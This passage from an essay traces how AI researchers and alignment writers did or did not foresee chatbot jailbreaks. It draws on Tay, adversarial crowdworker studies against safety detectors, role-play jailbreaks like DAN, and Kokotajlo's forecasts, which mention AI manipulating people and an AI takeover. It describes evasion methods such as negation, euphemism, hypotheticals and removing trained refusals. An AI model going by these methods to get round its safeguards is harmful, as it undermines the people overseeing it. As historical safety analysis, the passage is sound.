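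Much of the research on adversarial examples was still about changes too small for a person to notice, such as slightly altered pixels. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to study a wider range of attacks. They pointed out that malicious software doesn't have to resemble harmless software as long as it gets past the detector. Jailbreaks support this criticism, because a long prompt that tells a chatbot to play a rule-breaking character can work even though a person would easily spot it.

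Researchers who built chatbots had a more practical reason to think about attackers. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to post offensive messages. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues cited Tay in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), their attempt to make a detector of offensive language harder to fool. They worked at Facebook, as LeCun did, and published their paper a month before his article.

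Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the detector would mark as safe. They collected 1,000 of these, retrained the detector on them, and repeated the process against the new version, for three rounds in all. When workers wrote offensive messages without having to beat the detector, 18% contained profanity. When they had to beat it, this fell to 2.6% in the first round and 1.2% in the third. Workers moved to the nearest unblocked strategy, using more negation and figurative language.

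The second version of the detector missed every message in the next batch, because workers had chosen those messages to fool it. After retraining, it scored 64 out of 100 on similar messages, using a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. Workers then found another 1,000 messages that the retrained detector missed, though their average scores fell with each round. In this small experiment, attackers kept finding new gaps, and the gaps became harder to find. Four years later, the contest that produced DAN's many versions had the same two main results.

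*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to whole conversations. Crowdworkers tried to get chatbots to say something unsafe, and the researchers collected 5,784 dialogues. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the chatbots had written a third of those. The researchers then compared separate classifiers with "baked-in" safety, which trains the chatbot itself to give safe replies. They noted that anyone who downloads a model can remove a separate classifier. They were right, but baked-in safety turned out to have a similar weakness, since people can now cheaply remove trained refusals too.

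Companies were also attacking their own chatbots. Google's *LaMDA* (2022), published ten months before ChatGPT, includes instructions for testers to provoke unsafe replies and be "as creatively provocative as possible". Developers therefore knew that users would attack chatbots, even if they underestimated how easily users would succeed.

Hendrycks and colleagues came closest to joining this practical work with the concerns of alignment writers. They warned that future models might, "when prompted carefully", make it easy to produce content such as instructions for building bombs. Their immediate concern was that developers wouldn't know what their models could do, not that users would get past a safeguard. But they also wrote that defenses were struggling to keep pace with attacks, and that short patches couldn't rid machine-learning systems of errors. They suggested that a company might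 be able to defend a private model in practice if attackers could send it only a limited number of queries. Monitoring and bans now help by limiting queries in this way.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) recommended testing learned reward functions for loopholes before FAR.AI wrote about exploitable reward models in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Three of the 2021 paper's four authors later studied these problems directly: Nicholas Carlini in the tests of 12 published defenses, John Schulman in the work on overoptimization, and Jacob Steinhardt in *Jailbroken*.

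### A forecast with users in it

The most specific forecast from an alignment writer was Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021), a year-by-year story about the near future. In the story, a chatbot offends a group of people, they post screenshots, and the company changes the training to prevent a repeat. Some companies also try to stop their chatbots from claiming to have feelings. Users quickly find ways to "route around the censorship", such as using euphemisms or asking what the chatbot would feel if it had feelings.

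This describes the attackers, a method and the companies' response, all of which resemble what happened after ChatGPT came out. But Kokotajlo put it in a parenthesis, set it in 2026 instead of 2022, and wrote about users who want a chatbot to discuss its feelings. He didn't connect it to requests for dangerous information.

Judging this passage without the rest of the story would also be misleading, because a writer who makes 100 claims that each have a 10% chance of coming true should expect about ten successes by luck, and readers will remember those. Kokotajlo reviewed his predictions in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had correctly expected AI assistants and models that reason for longer before answering. He said he had basically been wrong to expect AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political territories.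 Overall, he thought reality had been closer to the story than he expected when he wrote it. That record is better than luck would explain, but it mostly reflects his understanding of the technology and the industry, and doesn't test whether strong optimizers defeat safeguards.

The story also anticipated how people would argue about the evidence. In its version of 2025, researchers tempt AI systems to betray people and get some shocking results, but few people are shocked because other researchers can get the same systems to refuse to kill anyone, or to explain that Islam is true. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had included the religious example as a control, since if an AI will say anything under enough pressure, its alarming statements reveal little. He had later tried the religious example on ChatGPT, and mostly succeeded after a lot of coaxing.

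### What few people expected

Alignment writers and machine-learning researchers had different blind spots:

| Feature of jailbreaks | Alignment writers | Machine-learning researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users do the attacking | Seldom discussed | Expected after Tay, and tested with crowdworkers |
| A model can recognize harm and still answer | Expected mainly of an AI with its own goals | Seldom discussed |
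| Role-play and persuasion work | More worried about AI persuading people | Early attackers mostly used offensive language and probing questions |
| An AI can fall for tricks that few people would | Seldom discussed | Well known for altered images and text |
| Companies patch for years without a catastrophe | Shah considered it possible | LeCun expected it |

Alignment writers neglected ordinary users partly because they chose to write about other dangers. In a December 2021 interview, Daniel Filan asked Christiano what a bad outcome from AI might look like (Filan, 2021). Christiano imagined a world in which machines do nearly all the important thinking, as if every person had ten bad employees who wanted something else, and people gradually lose track of what is going on. A user who tricks an obedient chatbot has little to do with that danger. Arbital similarly advised against ever facing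 an adversary smarter than people, which left little reason to study how well a weak AI would resist ordinary users.

The two fields also had incomplete ideas about how an AI would break a rule. Xu and colleagues thought that safety should eventually be part of the chatbot itself, so that it would understand when it was saying something unsafe. Later chatbots often do seem to recognize a harmful request, yet they answer it anyway. Alignment writers had long expected a capable AI to understand people's rules and ignore them, but usually because it wanted something else. Hendrycks and colleagues came closer to describing jailbroken chatbots when they briefly noted that sociopaths have moral awareness but don't necessarily act morally. They were discussing how hard it is to turn learned values into actions, though, and weren't making a forecast.

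People also worried that AI systems would persuade humans, rather than that humans would persuade AI systems. Christiano thought a conflict with AI systems could involve their manipulating people, and Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda to change politics by 2024. Even in the discussion of Christiano's 2016 post, the person supervising the AI was the one who might be persuaded. Users later persuaded chatbots with invented characters and bad excuses. The earlier worry may still prove correct, since a single model can be both persuasive and gullible.

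Cicero, an AI that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, shows that an AI can be skilled at a task and still easy to fool. In 2022 it played well online against people who didn't know it was an AI. Kokotajlo recalled that Meta kept this secret because, in its tests, players who knew could more or less jailbreak Cicero into giving up its resources. In 2016, Christiano pointed out that ordinary security flaws are a problem because an attacker doesn't have to be much smarter than the defender to exploit them, which helps explain this kind of failure.

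LeCun's expectation that people would find mistakes and fix them matches the first four years of chatbots better than most alignment writing does. But some writers who feared a catastrophe also expected a period of successful patching. In Kokotajlo's story for 2024, AI systems pursue the wrong goals in obvious ways, and companies quickly correct them. The published version ends in 2026 with no disaster. He later said that he stopped there because the next part was hard to write, and that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027.
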